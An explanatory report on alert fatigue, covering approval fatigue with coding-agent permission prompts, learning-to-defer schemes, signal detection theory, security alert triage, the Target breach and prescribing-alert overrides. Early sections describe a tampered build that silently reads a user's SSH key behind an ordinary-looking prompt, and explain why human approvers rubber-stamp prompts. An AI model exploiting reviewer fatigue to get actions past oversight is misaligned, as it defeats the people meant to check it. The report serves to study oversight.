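# Alert fatigue and the decline of human answers under heavy query loads

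## What alert fatigue is and why it matters for AI systems that ask people

Alert fatigue is a sustained decline in how well people respond to alerts, alarms and requests for approval, caused by exposure to too many of them. Hospital staff experience it with drug-interaction warnings in prescribing software and alarms on bedside monitors. Security analysts and content moderators work under similar loads. Software developers now have the same complaint about AI programs that ask for permission, and usually call it "approval fatigue".

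A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code and runs commands on a developer's own computer. It may ask the developer for approval before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's agent face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Most of these requests are routine, such as listing a folder or running tests. But the agent may also ask to build a project that contains a library an attacker has tampered with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a build, in which the script silently reads the user's SSH key, a credential that opens other machines, while the prompt shows an ordinary build command. The developer should refuse this request, but may already have approved two hundred others that day.

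In this report, a query is any request for a human judgement, whether an alert, a flagged item, a question or a permission prompt. A deferring system is an AI system that stops and asks a human operator when it is unsure or when an action needs permission. Its escalation rate is the share of its actions or cases it passes to a human.

### Systems that ask when they are unsure

Coding agents mostly ask because a rule requires permission for certain kinds of commands, while other systems ask because they are uncertain. The standard version of this second approach in machine learning is "learning to defer", in which a gate sends each case to either a classifier (such as a program that sorts chest X-rays) or a human expert.

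*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a more ambitious form of asking, called inductive ambiguity identification. The system must detect when its training data fit several interpretations that disagree about the current case, and then ask the user which one is meant. The paper illustrates this with an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does well only because it has learned to measure brightness, since all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A system with this ability would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and would ask the user. The aim is to do this reliably while "querying the user only when necessary".

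In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, the learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit everything it has seen so far. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on a new case, the learner classifies it. If they disagree, the learner outputs "don't know", a human supplies the label, and the learner drops every hypothesis that predicted a different label. Under the right conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions.

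The scheme requires one of the hypotheses to be correct, and efficient algorithms exist only for simple families of hypotheses. A variant that relaxes the first requirement may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the problem's dimensions. The scheme also relies on the human's labels being correct. If the operator carelessly gives a wrong answer to the fortieth question of the day, the learner discards the correct hypothesis and keeps a wrong one, and nothing in the basic scheme restores the correct one.

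The idea of a system that checks with its user also applies to AI systems other than classifiers. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses advanced AI that carries out limited tasks on human orders. It lists the chance to query the user before and during a task as one reason such a system might be easier to make safe than one that pursues long-term goals on its own. A commenter on the entry objects that human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision "will rapidly become impractical". That objection concerns the amount of human effort required, whereas alert fatigue raises the worry that people's answers get worse as the system asks more questions.

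### The assumption that the answers stay equally good

What these schemes take for granted is that the human's answer is equally good however often the system asks for it. In learning to defer one can see the assumption in the mathematics. For a case *x* with true label *y*, the ideal gate passes the case to the expert when

P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(classifier's best guess is right | *x*).

The left side depends only on the case, not on how many cases the expert has already judged. Reviewer reliability, the probability that a reviewer judges a query correctly at a given workload, is therefore a constant here. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing methods for treating human experts as "static oracles with constant performance". In their model, the expert's performance rises to a peak during a warm-up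 period and then declines along an S-shaped curve. They simulate this curve, taking its shape from the psychology of fatigue, so their experiments test how a system could cope with a tiring expert but don't establish whether real experts tire in this way.

There is some direct evidence that reviewers' accuracy is not constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly identified as healthy, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. This means the radiologists called back more healthy women, whereas people usually imagine that a tired reviewer approves things too readily. The paper also examines records of online workers who label small pictures, and identifies nine who passed the official attention checks but still lost more than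 ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of a session. These selected cases show that such workers exist, but are little evidence of how common they are.

Law and company policy rely on the same assumption. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems, but argue that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". They add that the overseer of an AI agent is usually the user, who wants the job finished but must also check how the agent does it. Their position paper argues mostly from older research on automation, but the developer with the build command clearly has this conflict of roles.

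### Hits, misses and what a reviewer can get wrong

To test the assumption, we need to define exactly what a worse answer is. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, treats each yes-or-no judgement as an attempt to tell a signal from noise, which gives four possible outcomes. Suppose an agent sends a reviewer 1,000 requests, and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all cases that involve a real problem, is then 1%.

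| | Dangerous requests (10) | Harmless requests (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops the request | Hit: 8 | False alarm: 20 |
| Reviewer approves the request | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 970 |

("Correct rejection" sounds backwards for an approval. What the reviewer rejects is the idea that something is wrong.)

The catch rate is the share of dangerous items that the reviewer stops, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer stops, here 20 of 990, or about 2%. The positive predictive value is the share of "problem" verdicts that are correct, here 8 of 28, or 29%. The same table can describe a machine that raises alerts if "stops the request" is replaced with "raises an alert". The positive predictive value is then the share of alerts that signal a real problem, and it can be very low even for a good detector when real problems are rare.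 The term "false alarm" on its own means an alert that a machine raises when nothing is wrong.

Catch rate and false-alarm rate together yield two further quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells real problems from harmless cases. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before saying "problem". In the usual notation

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

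where *d′* is the sensitivity, *c* is the criterion, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The reviewer in the table has a *d′* of about 2.9 and a *c* of about 0.6. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the catch rate itself, which is a constant source of confusion.)

If the catch rate then falls to 50% and the reviewer still stops 20 harmless requests, *d′* drops to about 2.05, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. If the reviewer now stops only two harmless requests, *d′* is still about 2.9 but *c* rises to about 1.4, which means the reviewer can tell them apart as well as before but demands more evidence before objecting. Five dangerous requests get through in both cases, but a break might help with lost sensitivity and do nothing for a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion isn't necessarily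 a fault, because a sensible reviewer wants more evidence when stopping harmless work is disruptive and real danger is very rare.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

You can't tell from approval rates alone whether a reviewer is rubber-stamping, which means approving requests without examining them. Suppose that 97 of 100 requests are harmless and the other three are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves the 97 harmless requests. A reviewer who reads nothing and stops three requests at random also approves 97, but can expect to catch only 3% of the dangerous ones.

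The approval rate also changes little as a reviewer gets worse. The reviewer in the table approves 972 of 1,000 requests. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 10% and false alarms stay the same, the reviewer approves 979. In general, if false alarms stay the same, the approval rate rises by the drop in the catch rate multiplied by the base rate. When dangerous requests are rare, even a large drop in the catch rate therefore barely changes the approval rate.

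Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and sees this as a sign that many click by reflex. The company was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case careful users would have a similar approval rate. Measuring how often users catch dangerous requests requires knowing which requests are dangerous, so Anthropic also had a dangerous command planted in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers.

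Overriding an alert means dismissing it and going on with the action it warned against, which can also be right or wrong. A doctor who gets ten warnings, nine of them irrelevant to the patient, should override those nine.

A low catch rate doesn't prove fatigue either. The prompt for the poisoned build showed a harmless-looking command, which a fresh reviewer would very likely have approved too. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information, since the prompt does not show what the command will do to the user's files. To show fatigue, a study must find that the same person, with the same information, does worse as queries accumulate. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, described such a decline in themselves. They reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping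 the review when they were in a hurry. The study warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since habit or a deadline would produce the same record of approvals.

### A condition without an agreed measure

Medicine has decades of research on alerts but hasn't settled how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched for systematic reviews of electronic alerts to physicians and other providers, expecting to collect the definitions in use. Of the 22 reviews they included, only one had an operational definition, meaning a stated criterion for when fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as its measure of fatigue, even though the number of alerts is the supposed cause. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate, and ten the acceptance rate. Only three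 reported whether the overrides were appropriate, which is the most useful of these figures. Common terms are also ambiguous. Ray and colleagues group together an inappropriate-alert rate, which divides false positives by all alerts, and a false-alarm rate, which divides them by all harmless cases. With the numbers in the table above, these rates are 71% and 2%.

The definition of alert fatigue also matters in practice. In one study of prescribing alerts, doctors wrongly overrode warnings about drug interactions more often than other kinds, although these were not the warnings they overrode most. Ray and colleagues argue that doctors with alert fatigue would have stopped reading the warnings, and so would override every kind at about the same rate. The pattern suggests to them that the doctors may have misjudged these particular warnings, or that the warnings were badly designed. In that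 case, cutting the number of alerts might do little good and could remove some that patients needed.

Their own proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained decrease in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other things that affect how people engage with alerts. The baseline distinguishes people who have got worse from people who were never good at the task, and the word "sustained" excludes a brief drop during a busy week. They call the proposal hypothetical and say that it needs testing. It seems to be the best definition available, and the one at the start of this section follows it closely, but it has drawbacks. Somebody must judge whether each response was appropriate, which is slow and expensive. A doctor who stopped reading alerts years before the study began would show no decrease. And a dip that happens at four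 every night and ends by morning may not count as sustained, even though it matters to the patients who need care at that hour.

Four causes could produce such a fall, and they tend to occur together in real workplaces. A nurse at the end of a shift, for example, has also heard the most alarms. Low base rates make most alerts false, so people learn to expect that the next one will be false too. Habituation weakens the response to a warning that keeps recurring without consequence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers and their coding agents, cites research in which people gave repeated warnings less attention over time. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a person keeps watch for longer. Time pressure leaves too few seconds for each decision, so even a rested, skilled reviewer approves things without reading them.

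## Security alert triage, where most alarms are false

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. It is a good place to examine low base rates, the first of the four causes, because attacks are rare among the millions of ordinary things that computers do in a day. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) report in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that some centres work around the clock with hundreds of operators, and they list the overwhelming number of false alarms among the analysts' main difficulties.

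The alerts come from software that monitors logins, network connections and file changes. Signature detection compares this activity with patterns of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it, so it can catch new kinds of attack, but it may also flag harmless activity, such as an accountant working late. In triage, a first-tier analyst opens the alert, looks up the machine and the user, and either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a more senior colleague. Many centres give these analysts written procedures, called playbooks, for each kind of alert. Kersten (2023) notes that playbooks go out of date or cover only generic cases, and that in some centres the analyst does little more than carry out a fixed algorithm.

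### What a single alert is worth

Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value, here the probability of an attack given an alert:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alert | attack) × P(attack) + P(alert | no attack) × P(no attack)]

The probability that an alert is real is the number of real alerts divided by the total number of alerts. Suppose the software examines 1,000,000 events in a day, and 20 of them are attacks. It detects 90% of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless events. That produces 18 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an alert has about a 1.8% chance of being real.

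Most alerts are false even though the software makes few mistakes, because attacks are so rare. An alert is strong evidence of an attack, since an attack is 900 times as likely to trigger one as a harmless event is (90% against 0.1%). But the odds against an attack were about 50,000 to one before the alert, so they are still about 55 to one after it.

The example is a variation on one in Axelsson (2000), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations, which would produce about a million log entries a day. He assumed two attacks a day that each left traces in ten entries. His conclusion was that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such software can be, far more than its ability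 to recognise attacks. The worked example behaves in the same way:

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 18 | 10 | 64% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, detecting all 20 attacks would raise the positive predictive value only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Axelsson set his target at the false-alarm rate in the bottom row. In the published tests he reviewed, several real detectors had rates ten to a thousand times higher, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real.

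Axelsson was writing in 2000 and acknowledged that his attack rates were guesses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one working SOC between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 80,000 a day. The centre's records for the same period contain 11 successful attacks, about one for every ten million alerts. That ratio isn't a positive predictive value, because one attack can set off many alerts and an alert about a failed attempt isn't false. The records also can't include attacks that went unnoticed. Still, they suggest that Axelsson's assumption of two attacks a day was, if anything, too high for successful attacks.

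### People miss what they rarely see

The software discards nearly all of the million events, leaving the analyst a queue of 1,018 alerts, of which 18 are real. The software's positive predictive value is therefore the analyst's base rate. A base rate of 1.8% wastes much of the analyst's time and may also impair their judgement.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered, semi-transparent pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

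Some of these misses happen because people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they answer before they have finished looking. In some experiments, the effect disappeared when people could correct their last response, but with realistic X-ray images of luggage it persisted even then.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press account of a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, reports that specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a setting where it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, an article about inserting test items to make targets seem less rare, reports that airport screeners show the effect too.

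Some kinds of attack are rare even in a centre that deals with attacks all the time. In a baggage-screening game, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared in less than 0.15% of cases. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The research article, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced accuracy by about the same amount. The result may not carry over from a game to a workplace, and the rarest items may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. If it does carry over, an analyst who might see stolen passwords every week and a tampered software update once in a career is most likely to miss the tampered update.

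All of these tasks involve looking at pictures, whereas an analyst mostly reads text and looks things up. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) ran the experiment closest to security work, giving people a simulated office job with 300 emails to handle. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the participant. At 1%, each attack was significantly more likely to succeed. In its account of the experiment, the security company Kaspersky points out that there were only 33 participants, all students, and that it would be premature to accept the result blindly. The result agrees with the much larger literature on visual search, which makes it more believable than it would be alone.

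If the effect holds in security work, better automation can make the human part of the job harder. A filter that blocks most attacks before anyone sees them makes attacks rarer in the queue, and analysts would then miss a larger share of those that remain. A filter that removes harmless alerts makes attacks a larger share of the queue. AI triage tools could do either, so their effect on analysts depends on which kind of case they remove.

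Applying the miss rates from the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues to the 18 real alerts in the example gives a rough sense of scale. An analyst who missed 7% would catch about 17 of them, and one who missed 30% would catch 12 or 13. Since the software had already missed two of the 20 attacks, the combined catch rate would fall from about 84% to 63%, even though only the number of harmless alerts had changed. The experiment used pictures of tools, so this shows only that an effect of that size would matter.

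### Do people see less, or demand more?

Searchers who miss rare targets may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a target. The best evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a condition where 1–30% of displays contain a target with one where about half do.

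When targets were rare, the criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there may be no difference. People in these experiments could apparently still tell a weapon from a hairdryer when weapons were rare, but they needed to be surer before reporting a weapon.

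The 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, as one would expect if small studies with weak results tend to go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to exclude more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because too little data was reported for them.

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when searchers learned after every display whether they had been right. When people sort items into categories without feedback, the opposite can happen, and they start to include doubtful cases in the target category as it becomes rare. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in real jobs.

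An analyst who closes a real alert usually hears nothing unless the attack comes to light later, while one who escalates a harmless alert may hear about it the same afternoon. From this patchy feedback, analysts mostly learn that escalating was a mistake. It's hard to say how they respond, but a shift towards a stricter criterion for escalating seems, very tentatively, more likely than a shift towards a looser one.

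Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. Sixty people each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People whose minds had wandered missed more Ts and also reported more Ts that weren't there. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for the bulk of the low-prevalence effect.

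More misses and more false alarms together suggest a loss of sensitivity, which fits poorly with the meta-analysis. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. They varied how rare the targets were but couldn't assign people to let their minds wander, so the causal claim is weaker than the title suggests. People may also have noticed a careless answer and inferred that they hadn't been concentrating, although the researchers withheld feedback to make this less likely. For now, far more evidence supports the stricter criterion, and boredom is a plausible additional cause.

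### When a stricter criterion is reasonable

An analyst who only wanted to be right as often as possible should close all 1,018 alerts unread, and would be right 98.2% of the time. That is clearly a bad policy, because a missed attack costs much more than a wasted investigation. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, investigating it is worthwhile when

*p* × (cost of a missed attack) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a wasted investigation).

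If an alert has a 1.8% chance of being a real attack, investigating it is worthwhile whenever a missed attack costs more than about 56 times as much as a wasted investigation. A breach can cost millions and an investigation might take twenty minutes, so by this calculation the analyst should investigate every alert.

At twenty minutes each, 1,018 investigations take 339 hours, which is a day's work for 42 people. A centre with five analysts has to leave most of the queue uninvestigated. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detection software useless. A stricter criterion is a reasonable response to this shortage if the analysts spend their limited hours on the alerts with the strongest evidence. Lower sensitivity has no such justification,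 because the analysts then find fewer attacks in the same number of hours. A manager has to count both needless escalations and missed attacks to tell which of the two has happened.

### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less often, or more slowly, to an alarm because earlier ones were false. In the low-prevalence effect, a searcher looks at the picture but misses a rare tool. With the cry-wolf effect, an analyst who distrusts the detector may never open the alert.

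People might also use probability matching, which means responding to about the same share of alarms as are real. This is usually a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are real, responding to a random 75% of them is the right choice 62.5% of the time, whereas responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. With the queue of 1,018 alerts, an analyst who matched would open 18 at random and could expect to find a real attack among them on about one day in three. Matching does less harm when people have other information about which alarms to take seriously.

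Axelsson assumed that security staff would tolerate a false-alarm share of at most about 50%, and thought even this optimistic, given research on operators in power stations and other industrial plants. At his own site, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day. He believed that with so few real alarms, the security officer would learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to check each one. This was a prediction, and he noted that nobody had run experiments on it in intrusion detection.

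The prediction separates distrust from overload. Removing half of the queue at random should help analysts if they fail because they have too many alerts, but it should do very little if they fail because so few alerts are real, since 1.8% of the remaining alerts would still be real.

### What analysts say about their alarms

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives*. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four didn't. Eighteen thought that automated systems could not handle detection and first analysis without a human.

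The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. The practitioners attributed most of their "false positives" to what they called benign triggers, which are alerts that are technically correct but have a legitimate explanation. For example, the software may correctly report that a machine runs a vulnerable version of Java, when the organisation knows this and keeps the old version because another program needs it. Benign triggers call for no response, but they aren't false alarms in the strict sense.

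This distinction matters because the Bayes' rule calculation above counts every harmless event as a chance for the detector to make an error. If most unwanted alerts are benign triggers, a more accurate detector won't remove them, because the alerts are already correct. Removing them would require information about which old machines the organisation has decided to keep. The distinction may not matter much for analysts' habits, though, since they could learn to ignore a correct alert that never requires action just as easily as a false one.

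Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and others, in which SOC practitioners did not see false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that confusion over the term "false positive" may explain some of the disagreement. Both studies relied on small groups of people describing their own work. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited through senior managers, who passed the survey on to their staff, and didn't measure how many attacks analysts missed. Their study is good evidence about what analysts find tiresome and why they distrust certain tools, but it can't establish that 99% of alarms are false or that analysts get worse as alarms accumulate. Some centres also judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which would encourage hasty decisions even with a much better detector.

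Security companies publish larger surveys with more dramatic numbers. Bitdefender's *Every hour SOCs run, 15 minutes are wasted on false positives* takes the figure in its title from sponsored surveys. Security Magazine summarises a 2022 report in which 62% of respondents said that alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* describes a survey by the detection company Vectra in which practitioners complain that false alarms let real threats through. These surveys are weak evidence, because the companies behind them often sell a remedy and the respondents estimate from memory instead of counting. Few respondents are likely to separate benign triggers from false alarms unless asked. Most importantly, wasted hours and staff turnover don't measure how many real attacks an analyst closes by mistake.

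### The Target breach

The best-known case of ignored alerts is the attack on the American retailer Target in late 2013. The attackers stole data on 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote the official account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

According to the staff, the attackers installed software on 30 November to move the stolen data out of Target's network, and updated it on 2 and 3 December. Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts each time, and Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The security team did not react to the alerts. The data began to leave on 2 December, and Target's officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

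FireEye's system could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's team had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a blog post quoting Reuters, cites two experts who said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off, because it was known for flagging harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. False alarms had therefore weakened Target's defences before anyone ignored an alert. Target didn't trust the system to act alone, so every detection became a query that a person had to answer, and that answer was the only safeguard.

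There is little evidence for the common account of this story as a simple case of alert fatigue. The Senate staff relied on press reports and outside analyses, and wrote that Target "appears to have failed" to respond. They did not establish how many other alerts the team received that week, or how it had responded to similar ones before. Alahmadi and colleagues add that Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to its Minneapolis SOC, which took no action. If so, the first-tier staff gave the right answer, and the failure happened one level up, where the queue was probably shorter.

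Hindsight makes the alerts look more obvious than they probably were. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) reports that Target's finance chief made a similar point to the committee, saying that the company was reassessing its judgements with the benefit of new information. We know about these alerts because they turned out to be real. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many equally urgent alerts the same team had investigated that autumn and found harmless.

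## Prescribing alerts and the habit of dismissing them

Hospitals can check dismissed alerts more thoroughly than Target could. Prescribing software stores each warning along with the doctor's response, and reviewers can read the patient's chart to judge whether the doctor was right. These records are also useful for studying repetition, the second of the four causes, because a doctor may see the same warning about the same patient several times a year.

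A doctor might dismiss a repeated warning because they have seen it so often that they no longer take it in. They might also have a good reason, such as having looked into the same warning a few months earlier and found that it didn't apply. Much of the difficulty in this research comes from telling these cases apart, because the doctor clicks the same button in both.

### How a warning interrupts a prescription

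A clinical decision support system is software that checks a patient's record against medical rules and advises the doctor. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes one used in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. A doctor in one of these practices might prescribe tamsulosin, a prostate drug, to a man who already takes sildenafil (Viagra).

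1. The doctor enters the order, and the software compares the new drug with the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 rules about drug interactions.
2. One rule matches, because the two drugs together can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure. A warning appears that describes the interaction and often suggests what to do.
3. The doctor must respond before going on, either by cancelling the order or by overriding the warning. (The software allowed no override for the most dangerous pairs and didn't interrupt for the mildest.)
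4. To override, the doctor picks a reason from a short list, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". A doctor who picks "other" is supposed to type an explanation.
5. The order goes through, and the software stores the two drugs, the date, the prescriber and the reason.

The reason recorded for an override doesn't show whether the doctor read the warning. In a sample of 496 overrides, doctors picked "other" 98 times and typed an explanation in only 18 of those cases. The patients' notes contained a possible reason for 70 of the remaining 80, so a missing explanation doesn't necessarily mean the doctor was careless.

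### How often doctors override

In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found an override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%, with an interval from 85% to 95%.

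The two intervals barely overlap, probably because there is no single underlying rate for both papers to estimate. The earlier analysis reports an *I*² of 100%, which means that practically all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. In the preprint, the rates in individual studies range from 55.4% to 95.7%. The pooled figure is an average over whichever hospitals published their numbers, so a different set of hospitals would give a different average, and the confidence interval around it is a poor guide to the rate another hospital will find.

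Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used the decision support they were offered. Average use in those 55 was 34.2%. The trials cover many kinds of advice besides drug warnings, so this figure isn't comparable with the override rates. True use may be lower if researchers are less willing to publish low figures.

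### How many overrides were wrong

Identifying inappropriate overrides requires a chart review, in which pharmacists or doctors read the patient's record and judge each override against agreed criteria. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

Part of this range comes from the type of warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, gives separate figures for each type. Three of its studies, from different settings, found the following shares of overrides to be appropriate:

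| Subject of the warning | Outpatient clinics | Teaching hospital | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2% | 88% |

Doctors override most allergy warnings, and they are usually right to, often because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Slight et al. (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of them for inpatients and 77% for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate.

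Overrides also depend on the software's rules. In the intensive care study, about half of the overridden kidney warnings concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant, and the hospital's previous software had not issued them.

Reviewers also apply different standards. In the Boston practices, Slight and colleagues first judged overrides mainly by how dangerous the drug combination was, and accepted 338 of 496, or 68%. They then checked whether the doctors had done what they said they would do. In 121 of the acceptable overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43. Overall, the doctors had followed through in 214 cases. If an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor follows through, the share falls from 68% to 43% for exactly the same decisions. (The sample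 came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so neither figure describes a typical doctor.)

Reviewers within a study usually agree closely, which shows that they applied the same criteria consistently, but other researchers might have chosen different criteria. Five of the 23 studies in the systematic review examined harm from medicines, and all five reported more harm when overrides were judged inappropriate, which is some evidence that the judgements are meaningful.

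A high share of mistakes among overrides can be a sign of good warnings. In the intensive care study, doctors overrode only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers judged just 14% of those overrides appropriate. When doctors follow nearly every warning, the few overrides are likely to be mistakes. If the reviewed overrides were typical, doctors wrongly dismissed about 2% of these warnings. The equivalent figure for allergy warnings was higher, at about 14%, because doctors overrode far more of them, even though most of those overrides were correct. A hospital that wants to know how often its doctors wrongly dismiss warnings should divide the wrong overrides by all warnings, not by all overrides.

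Doctors can also be wrong to follow a warning, although few studies check for this. One that did, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, covers 382 warnings about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode. Doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 and not overridden the other 182. Reviewers found only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the warnings that doctors did not override were irrelevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose warnings seemed likely to be poor, but the result is still a reason not to count every accepted warning as a success.

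### Too much to process, or too much of the same?

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two competing explanations for why doctors override alerts. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time or mental capacity to pick out the alerts that matter. If this is right, they should accept a smaller share of alerts when the alerts are numerous, uninformative or attached to complicated patients. The second is desensitization, in which clinicians respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it before. In that case, acceptance of a new alert should peak early and then decline.

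The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. The records covered about 431,000 visits, 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccination that was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the more than 4,000 reminders they received each year and almost none of the roughly 1,000 drug warnings.

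No validated measures of overload existed for such records, so the researchers devised their own. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the number of alerts per visit and a count of the patients' other illnesses. They could not judge the relevance of more than a million alerts by hand, so they used the share of repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

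Their statistical model has roughly this form:

log(expected acceptances) = log(alerts received) + *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (reminders per visit) + *b*₂ × (share of repeats) + …

The first term on the right turns the number of acceptances into a rate. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives a rate ratio, the factor by which acceptance changes when that predictor rises by one unit. For reminders, the main results were:

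| Change in the predictor | Rate ratio for acceptance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60–0.82 |
| Repeats up by five percentage points | 0.90 | 0.86–0.95 |
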